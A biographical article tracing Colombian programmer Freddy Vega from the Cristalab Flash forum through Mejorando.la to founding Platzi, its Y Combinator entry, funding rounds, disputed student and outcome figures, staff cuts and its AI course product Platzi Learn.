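# Freddy Vega: from self-taught Colombian programmer to founder and CEO of Platzi

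## Learning to program and building Cristalab, to 2010

John Freddy Vega is a Colombian programmer and entrepreneur. He is the co-founder and chief executive of Platzi, an online school that teaches technology and business skills in Spanish and has had about seven million students, according to Semana's *La IA cambia a Platzi por dentro y por fuera* (2026). Vega taught himself programming and has since spent more than twenty years building places where others can learn to code. His career is a useful example of how programming skills spread in Latin America outside universities. He also speaks publicly about artificial intelligence in the region. In *Freddy Vega de Platzi, revela cómo la IA ayudará a superar problemas*, Duran San Juan (2026) reported his argument that Latin American countries should build US models into their own national software instead of trying to replicate them.

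Most accounts of the early years seem to come from Vega himself, through his CV, podcast introductions and conference speaker biographies. The main exception is the forum of Cristalab, the Spanish-language community for web designers and developers that he founded in 2004. Its old threads were written at the time and show what Vega and the members did there.

### First programs, on a calculator

Vega grew up in Suba, a district in the north-west of Bogotá. In a 2022 interview, the Argentine news site Infobae called it a "popular" neighbourhood, which in Spanish means working-class. Vega saw his path from there to running a company as partly a statistical irregularity, but told the interviewer that other people who follow similar paths also get results.

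Vega taught himself to program at about 13 on a borrowed Casio calculator, according to the introduction to Latitud Podcast's *Building the largest tech school in Latin America*. A programmable calculator stores and runs short lists of instructions. Even with a tiny screen and little memory, a beginner can learn most of the basic ideas of programming on one, including variables that hold a number, conditions, and loops that repeat a step. *ENGLISH CHRONICLE* (2023), a student's exercise for an English class, gives his first language as BASIC, a simple language meant for beginners. The source is weak, but the detail is plausible because Casio sold several calculators that ran some form of BASIC.

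Vega was probably 16 or 17 when he started Cristalab, and 17 looks a little likelier. Latitud Podcast's introduction and a biography from Startup Grind, a network that hosts talks by company founders, give his age as 16, while the student's exercise gives 17. Torre's *Freddy Vega*, a CV on a recruitment site, dates the founding to January 2004. Infobae gave his age as 35 in the spring of 2022, so he was born between the spring of 1986 and the spring of 1987. That makes him 17 in January 2004, unless his birthday falls between late January and the spring, in which case he was 16. The January date may be rounded, because most entries on the CV begin in that month, and if the site went up some months earlier, 16 becomes more likely.

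### Flash, and why people learned it from one another

Cristalab developed around Flash, a program from the American company Macromedia, which Adobe bought in 2005. Web pages of the period were mostly text and still pictures, and the scripts that could make a page move or respond ran differently from one browser to another. Flash avoided this problem by playing its files through a browser plug-in, so they looked much the same on every machine. The author drew objects on a "stage", arranged them frame by frame along a timeline, as in an animated film, and added code in Flash's own language, ActionScript, to make them react to the visitor. Smashing Magazine's *Carlos Pinho* credits Flash with bringing motion and interactivity to the browser. Adobe ended support for Flash in 2020.

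Flash combined design and programming, and few people came to it knowing both. In May 2007, flashermx (2007) asked Cristalab's members in *Los que usan Flash son o tienen* whether Flash users had a designer's body with a programmer's soul or the reverse. One programmer replied that he liked Flash because he could add interactive objects without checking whether each browser would accept his JavaScript. But he had expected a conventional programming tool like Visual Basic and found a blank stage and a timeline. He wrote that he still understood neither the designer's side of the program nor the programmer's.

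Language was the other obstacle, because much of the technical material was in English. A thread from the forum's first year shows how a Spanish-speaking community could help. On 12 July 2004, La100rra (2004), a member from Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, asked in *Offbeat_Client_2004* whether anyone had used a new server program for Flash, and pasted in the maker's English description and installation steps. Vega answered in Spanish the same day. He had not tried the program, but he deduced that it would need a dedicated server, and that La100rra would have to run it at home because a commercial hosting company would not install it. It looked to him like an ordinary XMLSocket server, which keeps a line open to a Flash file so that the two can exchange messages, and he said such servers were always useful. The English text included none of this hosting advice, which readers needed to decide whether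 the program was worth trying.

### How Cristalab worked

Cristalab had a library of tutorials, a forum and a blog, and members wrote for all three. The tutorials were practical and came with code to copy. In *Clase para subir bajar archivos de un servidor en as3*, the writer complains that making a Flash page send files to a server is tedious, then provides ready-made ActionScript to do it. *Pac man en as 3.0* explains how to make a whole game. The reader opens a document 500 pixels square, animates the Pac-Man figure, draws each piece of the maze's border on its own frame, and makes the pill from a circle with a radius of about ten pixels. The code comes after these steps, and for the maze's grid the writer uses a component from an earlier tutorial by another member, Zguillez. As a library like this grows, new lessons have more old ones to build on.

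People also posted their work on the forum for criticism, which a beginner working alone with a manual could not get. When javier_choi (2007) posted a first website in *Sitio nuevo*, Mariux, one of the more senior members, replied within the hour. Mariux wrote that the colours and thin lettering made the text very hard to read and that the music should be off when the page opens. Mariux called the design pretty and elegant for a first attempt, but said it gave visitors no information about the business.

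A half-serious system of ranks kept this going. The forum displays each member's total of tutorials, articles and examples beside every post, and a "clabLevel" that seems to count messages. Regulars held the title "Claber". Moderators were "BOFH", for Bastard Operator From Hell, an old joke among system administrators about a colleague who torments the users. Vega, who posted as Freddie, was both a BOFH and the administrator, and listed his position as "Conserje de Cristalab" (caretaker of Cristalab).

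Vega's totals on Cristalab are 53 tutorials, 597 articles and 43 examples. The same numbers appear beside his posts from 2004 and 2007, so they must be later sums that the software prints next to everything he wrote. Zguillez, who lived in Barcelona, wrote the most tutorials, 85, but only 17 articles, so Vega published far more of the site's running news and commentary.

Vega was also involved in the technical side of Cristalab. In January 2007, xXmusic (2007), in *Sobre programas de diseño Webs*, asked which design program had been used to make the site. Another member, citing the list of frequently asked questions, answered that it was Dreamweaver, a popular page editor, and added that good work depends on the maker's knowledge, not the tool. Vega acknowledged that the list was out of date and said Cristalab was by then being programmed in Eclipse and Aptana, which are editors for people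 who write code directly. This is consistent with his CV, which lists him as the site's manager as well as its founder.

### Money and size

It is unclear how Cristalab earned money, if it did. The best-known hint comes from a prank. On 31 October 2006, Cristalab published a long announcement in English, written in the style of Bill Gates, saying that the site now belonged to Microsoft's MSN. The page header displayed the Windows XP wallpaper. Some members mourned, one complained of not understanding the English, and others asked why Microsoft would want a community devoted to Adobe's products and open-source software. A later update said that Freddie had bought Cristalab back.

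While the joke ran, a message signed by the Cristalab team said the site was being sold because it had grown too big for a couple of people to keep paying for the server themselves. A hoax is poor evidence of how the site was funded, but members had to find this explanation believable, which suggests they thought a few people were paying for the site. The same page carries an advertisement for a live database course, which was added later than 2006 because the course covers MongoDB and Redis, both first released in 2009.

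Several sources call Cristalab the largest community of its kind, but they define the kind differently and give no membership count. In a biography on Y Combinator's site, which Zero G Talent's *Freddy Vega* reproduces, Vega calls it the largest Spanish-language Flash and ActionScript community on the web. ASU+GSV Summit's *Freddy Vega* calls it the largest community of web developers in Spanish, and Startup Grind says it had become the largest community of developers in Latin America six years after its founding. One Young World's *Freddy Vega* compares it to Stack Overflow, the English-language site where programmers answer each other's questions. Vega's own CV makes the most modest claim, that it was "one of the biggest" in Latin America. Latitud Podcast ranks Cristalab first but, two sentences later, calls the project of Christian Van Der Henst, who ran the rival community Maestros del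 Web, "equally successful".

The forum itself shows that Cristalab was large and busy. Members wrote from Lima, Mexicali, Zaragoza and Barcelona, so its reach went beyond Latin America. The Pac-Man tutorial's address includes the thread number 97,655. If the software numbered threads in order, as forum programs usually do, members had started nearly 100,000 discussions by then. The claim that Cristalab was the largest forum of its kind rests on Vega's word and on biographies that probably rely on it.

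### The education record

In June 2007, a newcomer with an emoticon for a username asked whether anybody on the Cristalab forum had a doctorate, then said the simplicity of the examples had led him to expect that nobody did. The thread, now listed under the name Ph.L. (2007), in *en cristalab*, quickly drew replies. A member called RattaMono answered that he was self-taught, like most people there, and that papers and grades do not measure knowledge. Another wrote that he had been about to upload his first tip and had just learned that he needed a PhD. Someone asked Vega to give the newcomer a pronounceable name. Vega proposed "Ph.D.", Zguillez suggested "Ph.L." instead, for "Luuser Philosophiae", and Vega made the change 15 minutes after the request.

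Vega's own position was more complicated than the mood of that thread, because he was then enrolled at one university and teaching at another, according to the dates on the CV.

Vega's CV on the recruitment site Torre lists systems engineering at Universidad Piloto de Colombia, a private university, from 2003 to 2005, and "Software Engineer" at Universidad Nacional, the country's main public university, from 2006 to 2009. Neither entry mentions a completed degree, and Torre marks none of the education entries as verified. Universidad Nacional de Colombia's *Informe de autoevaluación del programa de pregrado de Ingeniería de Sistemas* (2006) gives the name of the second course as systems engineering, which Vega may have translated loosely.

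However, one sentence in Infobae says that Vega "graduated as an engineer". The wording is the journalist's own, and the sentence gives no university or year and misspells Van Der Henst's surname. An engineering degree in Colombia normally takes about five years. Neither period on the CV is that long, but the two together would be enough if the second university gave credit for work at the first, so Infobae could be right. Without a statement from Vega or a record from either university, it is unclear whether he graduated, so it is safer to write only that he studied engineering.

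The only source for Vega's teaching is his CV on Torre. It lists courses in web applications, internet development, user interfaces and rich internet applications (RIAs), which he taught from January 2004 to November 2007 at Universidad Piloto's branch in Girardot, a town on the Magdalena river south-west of Bogotá. RIAs are web pages that behave like desktop programs, and developers at the time often built them in Flash. If the dates are exact, Vega began teaching at 16 or 17, after a single year as a student at the same university and in the same month he founded Cristalab. That would be remarkable, but it is possible, because the subject was so new that a teenager with a busy website could know more about it than the staff. Outside confirmation would help.

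"Self-taught" accurately describes how Vega started but is misleading as a description of his whole education. He learned his first skills alone, on the calculator, before university. He then learned with others on Cristalab, where people corrected and helped one another, while he was also attending the two universities. As head of a company, he took executive courses at Harvard in 2017, Stanford in 2018 and INSEAD, a French business school, in 2019. Vega does not use his own case as an argument against universities. He told Infobae that civilization collapses if they fail, because basic research depends on them. His complaint was that 88 per cent of Latin Americans never attend one.

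## From Mejorando.la to Platzi and Y Combinator, 2010 to 2015

### Two rival communities

Cristalab had an older competitor, Maestros del Web ("Masters of the Web"), which the Guatemalan web developer Christian Van Der Henst started in 1997. The year comes from his friend Girón (2011), a photographer who blogs about Antigua, Guatemala, and who congratulated him on the site's fourteenth anniversary in July 2011 in *Maestros del Web in AntiguaDailyPhoto*. A year earlier, in *The Maestro Behind MaestrosdelWeb*, Giron (2010) had called the site one of the first in Latin America to teach people about the web in Spanish.

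Van Der Henst started the site because the few places that helped developers solve problems were all in English, according to LatamList's *Ep 52 Christian Van der Henst*, a summary of a podcast interview with him. It grew to 10 million page views a month while he studied for a master's degree in Barcelona and ran a team of four remotely at night. The traffic figure probably comes from Van Der Henst himself.

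He moved on from Maestros del Web by befriending Vega, whom LatamList describes as "a competitor". In 2010 the two launched a joint project called "Mejorando la Web" ("Improving the Web"). Vega later wrote in Platzi's launch post that the name was a parody of "Maestros del Web" ("Masters of the Web"). He did not explain the joke, but the names sound alike in Spanish, and improving the web is a humbler claim than being its masters.

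Vega wrote that when the project became serious he panicked and changed the name to mlw.io, and that after a few days of complaints they changed it again to Mejorando.la. The pair were still publishing under mlw.io in June 2011, so the short name lasted longer than his account suggests, at least as a web address. By February 2012 the press was calling the project Mejorando.la.

Maestros del Web and Cristalab were still separate partners in the project in 2012, and Vega's CV on Torre lists him at Cristalab until March 2015. Startup Grind therefore goes too far in describing their collaboration as a merger of the two communities.

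### From a weekly show to a paid tour

Mejorando.la began as a live programme about web technology that the two men streamed every Thursday. According to a 2012 speaker biography from TEDxUFM, an event at a Guatemalan university, the show was linked to in-person courses and to conferences across the Americas. It gave the founders a regular audience that they could later invite to events and courses.

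They also wrote a free guide for that audience, *Guía HTML5* (Vega and Van Der Henst, 2011), which taught the new version of HTML, the language used to write web pages. Its licence allowed non-commercial copying. *Guía HTML5* explains that browsers could now handle video, sound and animation without a plug-in, which is good evidence of how far Vega had moved from Flash. It compares Web Sockets, one of the new features, to the XMLSocket connections that Vega had discussed on Cristalab's forum in 2004. Many of its footnotes link to Cristalab tutorials.

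The guide also taught readers how to decide which browsers to support. Many developers avoided HTML5 because Internet Explorer 6, an old browser, could not display it properly. The guide used a week of statistics from a general-interest site, where 49 per cent of visitors used Internet Explorer and 14 per cent of those used version 6, or about 6.8 per cent of all visitors. It concluded, in crude language, that supporting them cost more than their visits were worth.

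A series of conferences followed, running from Chile to Mexico, which a third community, DesarrolloWeb, helped to organise. The Next Web's *Mejorando.la Conference will land in Mexico to discuss the future of web* (2012) previewed the Mexico City edition of 24 and 25 February 2012, which had twelve main talks on subjects such as HTML5 and programming for artists. According to the organisers, 500 people had signed up to attend in person and 50,000 had registered for the live stream. Many people who register for a stream never watch it, but if only a tenth did, the online audience would have been ten times the number signed up to attend in person.

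In 2012 Vega and Van Der Henst toured Latin America teaching basic classes on HTML5, online marketing and web design. Vega told Foggin (2018), in *Online education platform Platzi showcases the best of Colombian entrepreneurial talent*, that they started with around $2,000, taught in hotels and universities in 20 cities in 12 countries, and saved what they earned. They used those savings to pay for the online platform the following year.

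Almost everyone in the tour's classes, including the two teachers, had travelled to be there, according to LatamList, so the founders moved the course online. More than twice as many students joined as they had expected, the server crashed, and the first stream failed. Van Der Henst said the audience forgave them because they explained what had gone wrong, fixed it and kept teaching.

### The teaching model and the case against MOOCs

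"Platzi" was at first the name of the online platform. Vega dates its first courses to 2013, and in June of that year he presented it in a short talk at Google I/O, Google's developer conference, according to his CV. During live classes, students asked the teacher questions and worked together on shared notes, answers and projects. The Standard CIO (2015) reported that the teachers included people from Google, Microsoft and Facebook and that students got feedback in real time. The platform also offered recorded classes.

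Many of Platzi's students had poor internet connections, which made live video hard to follow. Vega told the Wall Street Journal that his solution was to compress the video heavily, and Latin Post's *Mexico-based Startup Platzi is Teaching Professional Skills to Latin America* (2016) repeats his account. Video compression saves data by storing mainly what changes from one frame to the next. Very little changes when a teacher sits in front of a camera, so Platzi could make a class play well at one megabit per second.

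Vega designed the model in reaction to massive open online courses (MOOCs), which are usually free and which many people start but few finish. He wrote in the launch post that he and Van Der Henst "hated" MOOCs for their low completion rates. He also thought they taught the wrong things, and said in 2016 that people wanted to learn from the best professionals in their industry, not to gain academic knowledge.

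The main evidence for Platzi's approach was the share of students who finished their courses. A 2015 article in the business magazine Fast Company, which Platzi quotes on its blog, put it at 70 per cent and said that Coursera and Udacity, two large providers of MOOCs, struggled to get above 10 per cent. The Standard CIO put Platzi's rate between 70 and 90 per cent. These figures seem to come from the company, and they compare different groups. Someone who has paid for a course has a reason to finish it, while someone who joins a free one may only want to see the first lecture. Live classes and shared work may well have helped, but a fair test would compare Platzi's students with paying students elsewhere.

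### The change of name and the founding date

The company then took the platform's name. The Standard CIO dates the change to 2014, which fits Vega's CV, where he became chief executive of Platzi that January and stopped being Mejorando.la's chief technology officer in May. But the company seems to have changed its name in stages. Platzi's announcement of the first PlatziConf, in 2015, refers to the 2014 conference as the "Mejorando.la Conferencia". The launch post for the new brand mentions a move to Mountain View, California, so it probably dates from late 2014 or early 2015. One reason the post gives is that "Mejorando.la" does not sound as good in English.

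Because Platzi started gradually, sources give different founding dates. Bloomberg Línea's *Freddy Vega and Christian Van der Henst* (2022) gives 2014, as does the company's entry in the directory of the accelerator Y Combinator. EdSurge (2016), Foggin and Startup Grind give 2013, while Zonebourse, a financial data site, gives 2012. The earliest candidate is January 2011, the date on Vega's CV for the start of his job at Mejorando.la, although the show had started in 2010.

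Each founding date matches a real step. Vega and Van Der Henst had a joint project from 2010, toured with paid classes in 2012, opened the online school in 2013 and began running it as a company called Platzi in 2014. The best founding date for the school is 2013, which is supported by the founders' own account and fits a March 2015 report by the technology news site TechCrunch that called Platzi two years old.

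### Getting into Y Combinator

Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley accelerator, invests a small sum in each of a group of young companies, coaches them for about three months, and then holds a Demo Day where they present to investors. It rejected Platzi's first application. According to LatamList, Van Der Henst almost did not apply again, but a mentor told him to give it another try.

Platzi's second application succeeded. Y Combinator selected the company in December 2014 as one of 114 from 5,600 applications, according to a 2015 Fast Company article. Platzi wrote that it had been part of Y Combinator since January 2015, when the programme began for the Winter 2015 (W15) group.

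Fast Company's numbers imply an acceptance rate of about 2 per cent. Platzi's announcement gives 60,000 applicants, which is hard to believe. Even if that figure counts people instead of companies, it would mean more than ten founders per application. The number more likely has an extra zero.

Platzi probably received a modest $120,000 from Y Combinator, which offered standard terms and invested that amount in Themidgame, another company in the group (Y Combinator, 2015). The contacts were more useful to Vega than the money. Fast Company wrote that he would not previously have dreamed of getting five minutes with a big-name Silicon Valley investor. Higher Ed Dive, summarising TechCrunch, reported that Platzi had joined to expand into the English-speaking world and was offering its English classes free for a time to attract people.

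The founders moved to Mountain View, where Y Combinator was based. Sam Altman, then its president and later the head of OpenAI, taught a class on Platzi about starting companies. In May 2015 he was due to speak at PlatziConf in Mexico, according to Platzi's *5 Important Years in the Career of Y Combinator's Sam Altman*. Platzi said the conference was the first event in Latin America to have Y Combinator as a partner.

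Vega gave advice to later applicants in Platzi's *YC Lessons from two Latin Americans who walked into Silicon Valley*. He told non-native English speakers that everybody at the interview is equally terrified, and that speaking more slowly than feels comfortable makes a person sound smarter. Most of the advice is about growth. A company should choose one number to measure, and its acceleration matters more than its size. The post warns that a company may raise nothing after Demo Day and should prepare for that, because companies can survive competitors and even a founder's death, but not running out of money. Years later, on investor Nathan Lustig's podcast, Vega made a similar point about knowing one's metrics.

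### The company in early 2015

Platzi was unusual in the W15 group because it already made a profit. Y Combinator's *Online Learning Service Platzi (YC W15) Wants To Give You Useful Tech* (2015) quotes a TechCrunch article that singled out the company's profitability and Colombian origin. According to an extract on FundersClub, an online investment platform, The Next Web reported on 23 March 2015 that Platzi had earned $2.7 million in revenue to date and that Y Combinator's investment was its first outside funding.

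The $2.7 million is a total for all the years up to then. The Standard CIO reported revenue of more than $1 million for 2014, and Fast Company wrote that Platzi was on track for $1.5 million in 2015. If 2014 revenue was only a little above $1 million, Mejorando.la must have brought in more than $1 million in earlier years, before it became Platzi, from the tour, the conferences and the first online courses.

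The number of students is less clear. Platzi claimed an audience of over 70,000 students when it announced its place in Y Combinator. Fast Company reported 80,000 monthly viewers, of whom 15,000 were paying customers, while Higher Ed Dive gave 80,000 as the number of registered users. Platzi's announcements of the time almost certainly counted people who watched for free as "students", so the 15,000 figure is better for comparing its size with a university's.

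Revenue of $1.5 million from 15,000 customers is about $100 each per year. By early 2016, a subscription cost $29 a month or $299 a year, according to Latin Post. If prices were similar in 2015, the average customer paid for three or four months, so Platzi would have needed to keep signing up new customers.

The team had grown from 3 people to over 30 in two years, with offices in Mexico, Bogotá and Mountain View. Most of the work stayed in Colombia. In March 2016, Latin Post reported 25 employees in Colombia, four in Mexico and three in the United States.

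### Was Platzi the first?

On his profile in Y Combinator's *Platzi*, Vega calls the company "Probably the first company with a hispanic market funded by YC". His One Young World biography drops the "probably", and LatamList says that Platzi is known as the first fully Latin American company in the accelerator. The Next Web's *US accelerators are embracing Latin American startups* (2019) goes further, saying that Y Combinator was not interested in Latin America until Platzi attracted its attention in 2015.

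Glio, a Brazilian startup, joined Y Combinator in the summer of 2013, before Platzi. Y Combinator's directory calls it the first Latin American company the accelerator backed. Co-founder João de Paula, who came from a small town outside São Paulo, got in after four applications, he said on the same podcast that had interviewed Van Der Henst. LatamList's summary of de Paula's episode also calls Glio the first Latin American startup in Y Combinator, although the site describes Platzi as the first too. *All 58 Y Combinator Latin American Startups* (Atkins, 2019) also lists Glio under Brazil.

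Glio does not contradict Vega's narrower claim, because "Hispanic" normally refers to Spanish speakers and Brazilians speak Portuguese. Regalii, a New York company also in the summer 2013 group, is harder to reconcile with the claim, because it served what would ordinarily be called a Hispanic market about a year and a half before Platzi. On the startup directory Gust, Regalii described its service as a way for Latinos in the United States to send shop gift cards by text message to their families in Latin America. FinSMEs (2013) reported that 7,200 shops in eight countries accepted its credits. Its founders included Edrizio De La Cruz, born in the Dominican Republic, and Iñigo Rumayor, from Saltillo in Mexico, according to Y Combinator's *Arcus*, the directory entry under the company's later name.

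Platzi may still have been the first company from Spanish-speaking Latin America to sell mainly to people there. None of the earlier companies above fits that description, but Atkins's list gives no entry dates, so another may have come first. It is also uncertain whether Platzi was the first from Colombia, because Themidgame's two Colombian founders joined the same winter. Platzi counted six companies with Hispanic founders in the group, including itself. Around the same time, Kat Mañalac, a Y Combinator partner, told The Next Web that the accelerator already had Latin American entrepreneurs and wanted more.

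## Platzi's growth, cuts and turn to AI products, 2016 to 2026

### Three rounds of investment

After Y Combinator's small investment, Platzi raised a $2.1 million seed round. The Wall Street Journal reported the round on 8 January 2016, according to the news list on FundersClub.

Foundation Capital, a venture capital firm, led the next round, a $6 million Series A. Millward (2019) reported the round in June 2019 in *Platzi Raises $6 Million to Bring More Online Education to Latin America* and put Platzi's total funding at $8.3 million. Foundation Capital dates the investment to 2018, so Platzi may have had the money for some months before announcing it.

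Platzi's Series B in December 2021 was about seven times as large as all its earlier funding combined. Prosus (2021), the internet investment group that led the round, announced $60 million and said this was its first investment in a Latin American education technology company. Foundation Capital's *Platzi Raises $50m Series B* gives $62 million in its text, as does The Mainstream, a news site summarising a TechCrunch interview with Vega. Prosus probably rounded down, and the $50 million in Foundation Capital's title looks like a mistake or an early figure.

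### Subscriptions and company licences

Platzi sells access to its whole catalogue instead of single courses. In 2019 it charged $29 a month or $299 a year, the same as in 2016, and accepted 20 currencies. One more subscriber costs an online school very little, but subscribers can leave when they run out of things to learn. Platzi therefore released about 30 new or updated courses a month and removed those more than eight months old, according to Millward.

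In the TechCrunch interview, Vega said that students had to sacrifice a month's salary to afford Platzi, and that he could make it cheaper within two years.

Platzi's other source of income was corporate training. Vega estimated in 2019 that it made up 20 per cent of the business, and he wanted it to provide as much as half of revenue. IBM, Facebook and Colombia were among the large clients and partners. By 2023, he was also trying to persuade big companies to train all their staff in AI, as he explained in Contxto's *Platzi pursues the next technological revolution with AI as a flagship*. He said executives often told him they did not know what AI was.

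In *The Skilling Imperative*, Isabel Prieto, Platzi's manager for Mexico, described the company's corporate service to Moreno (2025). Clients buy monthly licences and can reassign unused ones to other employees. Their managers can see who is studying and how they do in tests. Employees need 90 per cent to earn a certificate. Prieto also mentioned a partnership with a Mexican state to teach English to thousands of college and university students.

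Prieto said Platzi had 5,000 corporate clients. A year later, Vega told Semana that about 4,000 companies "use or have used" Platzi, so even the lower number includes former clients. It is unclear whether corporate sales ever reached half of revenue.

### What the student totals count

Platzi's student total has risen at every count, while its staff grew quickly and then shrank:

| Date | Students | Employees | Courses | Source |
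|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | 400,000 | – | over 130 | Foggin |
| June 2019 | 1 million | 117 | over 300 | Millward |
| December 2021 | 2.5 million | over 200 | "thousands" | Prosus |
| 2022 | 3 million | 360 | – | Infobae for students, Semana for employees |
| 2023 | 4 million | – | – | Contxto |
| July 2025 | over 6 million | – | 1,700 | Moreno |
| September 2026 | 7 million | 120 | 6,000 | Semana |

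The student totals are cumulative, so the seven million includes people who signed up in 2016 and never came back. Foundation Capital called them "registered students" in its post about the Series B, and Semana described them as students who "have passed through" the platform. Platzi was less careful in 2025, when a company summary on its website claimed more than 6 million "active students".

These totals are far larger than the number of paying users. The Mainstream reported that about 60 per cent of Platzi's students paid $300 a year, but that probably refers to current subscribers, a much smaller group than the 2.5 million students Platzi claimed at the time. If 60 per cent of the 2.5 million had paid, annual revenue would have been $450 million, which is not believable for a company with some 200 employees that was raising $60 million. Platzi does not seem to have published a count of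 paying users since 2015, when it had 15,000.

Platzi also grew less steadily than its investors were told. According to the Prosus announcement, its number of students had more than doubled every year since 2014. That is true of August 2018 to June 2019, but Platzi had one million students in June 2019, and doubling every year would have brought it to four million by June 2021. It claimed 2.5 million in December 2021.

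The 6,000 courses in Semana's article are hard to reconcile with Platzi's own count of 1,900 in 2025. Prieto said that the company published about 20 new courses a month, so the catalogue should have had roughly 2,100 by September 2026. Retired courses do not explain the difference, because even if Platzi had published 30 courses a month since mid-2019, it would have made fewer than 3,000 in all. The 6,000 may include private courses for client companies, or it may be wrong.

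### Claims about completion, jobs and income

In the 2025 interview, Prieto gave Platzi's three main claims about its results: 70 per cent of students finish their courses, 77 per cent of job seekers find work in technology, and 70 per cent of graduates double their income within a year. Platzi appears to have measured all three itself. Prieto did not say how many people the company had asked, how it chose them or how many answered.

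The completion rates reported for Platzi vary too much to come from one consistent measurement. Foggin reported roughly 90 per cent in August 2018. Ten months later, Platzi claimed between 50 and 70 per cent. Foundation Capital wrote "more than 70%" after the Series B, and in July 2026 El Financiero's *Platzi compra tecnología* (2026) gave 70 per cent for the English school alone, which had taught more than 200,000 people. Platzi probably changed what it counted, for example whether it included people who enrol in a course and never open it. A real fall of 20 points or more in the ten months after August 2018 is possible but unlikely.

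Prieto compared Platzi's 70 per cent completion rate with an industry average of 5 to 10 per cent. The rate is weak evidence that Platzi teaches better, because paying students differ from free ones and course length also affects completion. Prieto credited the result partly to short lessons, and people are more likely to finish a short course than a ten-week university-style one.

The 77 per cent figure for jobs is at least three years older than Prieto's interview. Infobae published it in 2022 as an official figure, along with the claim that 19 per cent of students had started a business. Prieto was probably repeating that figure, since technology companies cut many jobs between 2022 and the interview, and a new survey would be unlikely to produce exactly the same result.

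As a rough comparison, Coursera reported in 2023 that 30 per cent of its unemployed learners had a job after completing their most recent course. That figure also comes from the company, and Platzi's job seekers, unlike Coursera's, may include programmers who were changing employers. Neither company says how many similar people found jobs without taking a course, so the figures don't show whether the teaching helped.

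The boldest claim is about students' income. Vega told Dinero, a Salvadoran business site, that students earn 2 to 10 times as much after studying for 12 to 18 months. In the Prosus announcement, he said Platzi saw students "every day" go from a minimum wage of $300 a month to ten times that. Some students probably did, since a Colombian or Mexican programmer who finds remote work for a foreign company can earn $3,000 a month. But these cases are weak evidence of how the typical student fares. Dinero also cites an "impact study" in which more than 90 per cent of students improved their quality of life, but doesn't say who carried it out.

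Platzi's *El Estado de la Educación Digital en Latinoamérica 2025* (2026) reports that one in five students improved their professional position, which is the company's most modest claim and its most believable. It is compatible with the claim about doubled incomes only if few students count as graduates. If everyone whose income doubled also improved their position, graduates could be at most 29 per cent of the students in the report, and the income claim would describe a successful minority.

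At least one of Platzi's claims has grown as people repeated it. Foundation Capital wrote that over 90 per cent of Latin American technology startups employed a current or former Platzi student. In Prieto's version, former students are "behind 9 out of 10 startups in the region", which sounds as if they founded the companies.

No independent evaluation of Platzi's results seems to be public. Dipres, the Chilean government's budget office, has published one of a digital skills programme there. It used a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants who only just qualified with those who only just missed. The two groups are nearly the same in other ways, so a later difference in their jobs or pay is probably due to the programme. Platzi admits anyone who pays, but it also gives scholarships. If it ranks scholarship applicants, it could compare those just above and just below the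 cut-off.

Vega himself has sometimes been more cautious. In a July 2026 interview, *Freddy Vega, CEO de Platzi* (Gonzales, 2026), he said that no form of teaching can offer an absolute guarantee, but he also called education the only investment with a guaranteed lifelong return.

### The pandemic expansion

The pandemic closed schools and offices and sent millions of people online to study. Foundation Capital and Prosus, both investors in Platzi, expected the growth to continue. Foundation Capital wrote that the pandemic had compressed ten years of technology adoption into a few months, and that Platzi was hiring "A LOT". Prosus said the company would hire people to develop products, make courses and sell them.

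Platzi spent as much as $3 million a month on marketing during the pandemic, according to the notes for Vega's January 2026 appearance on the podcast *Dinstinto*. He now says the spending built "un monstruo" (a monster) that the company could not sustain. A full year at that rate would have cost $36 million, more than half of the Series B. Platzi's staff tripled, from 117 in June 2019 to 360 in 2022.

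Investment then became scarce. In Bloomberg Línea's *Threat of Layoffs Haunts Colombian Startups, But Job Supply Still Outstrips Demand*, an interview from around 2022, Vega predicted that the next 24 months would be "terrible" for Colombian startups. He said investors were no longer willing to cover startups' losses in exchange for faster growth, so founders had to cut spending or let their companies fail, which led to layoffs. Vega was speaking about startups in general, but Platzi had the same problem.

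### Why the staff fell by two thirds

By September 2026, Platzi had 120 employees, down from 360 and almost the same number as in June 2019. Vega told Semana that AI was the reason for the drop.

The best test of this explanation would be when people left, but Platzi does not seem to have publicly announced any layoffs. The only direct evidence is an anonymous Glassdoor review from November 2025, *Great team, but a culture that burns people out*, in which a software developer complained that "frequent layoffs have become normalized". One unhappy employee is a weak source, but the complaint suggests several rounds of cuts, with at least one fairly recent.

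Semana reported in September 2026 that Platzi had been profitable for more than a year and a half, so it was making money by about March 2025. It had probably cut much of its payroll by then, since it had spent heavily during the pandemic, although higher sales or lower marketing costs could also have helped it return to profit.

AI is unlikely to explain cuts made in 2022 or early 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022, and companies needed time to reorganise their work around such tools. Other online schools were cutting staff in the same period and gave different reasons. Coursera described extraordinary expansion in 2020, followed by a lower growth forecast and job cuts. Udemy blamed the worsening economy for its 2023 layoffs, Higher Ed Dive reported. Domestika, a Spanish company that sells creative courses, reduced its Latin American operations a year after raising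 $110 million, according to Bloomberg Línea's *Spanish Edtech Unicorn Domestika Downsizes Latin America Operations* (2023). The same month, *Big Wave of Layoffs This Month* (Fredes, 2023) described large cuts at startups across the region.

Vega's explanation is more convincing for the later years. AI has become good at writing lessons, making subtitles, answering students' questions and programming the website, which make up much of an online school's work. Prieto said in 2025 that Platzi already used AI for subtitles, summaries and answers to students, and could publish a course on a new technology within a week instead of months.

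Platzi probably hired too many people during the pandemic and had to let many go when investors stopped funding growth. AI then probably helped it stay small, and perhaps shrink further, while it kept adding students. Yearly staff numbers would show how much each cause contributed. Vega has a commercial reason to emphasise AI, because Platzi now sells an AI product to companies that want to train people faster and more cheaply.

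### Platzi Learn

The new product, Platzi Learn, turns a company's internal documents into training for its employees. An early version existed by July 2025, when Prieto said Platzi's staff made private courses for clients or taught the clients' experts to make them. Vega told Semana that Platzi had spent roughly the last 18 months developing an AI system that now does this work automatically.

A Platzi advertisement, which the advertising analysis site Motion has transcribed, demonstrates the process in front of an audience:

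1. The client enters the company's name. If the system has no information about the company, it gathers some.
2. The client chooses a measure to improve, such as how long new employees take to become productive.
3. The system suggests documents to upload. According to Platzi, these can be PDFs, slides or videos in their existing form. Semana's examples are operating manuals, sales processes and customer service rules.
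4. The client picks a language.
5. The system produces the course, with classes, simulations, assessments and feedback, and the client's managers can then follow their employees' progress.

Vega says all this takes less than an hour, and Platzi's website promises 30 minutes.

The simulations are the most original part. Platzi's entry in the Y Combinator directory compares them to a pilot's flight simulator. A salesperson might have to answer a customer's difficult objection, or a worker might have to follow a safety rule while a manager pushes to ignore it. Platzi had advertised its completion rate for a decade, but the entry says "The test is the work, not course completion".

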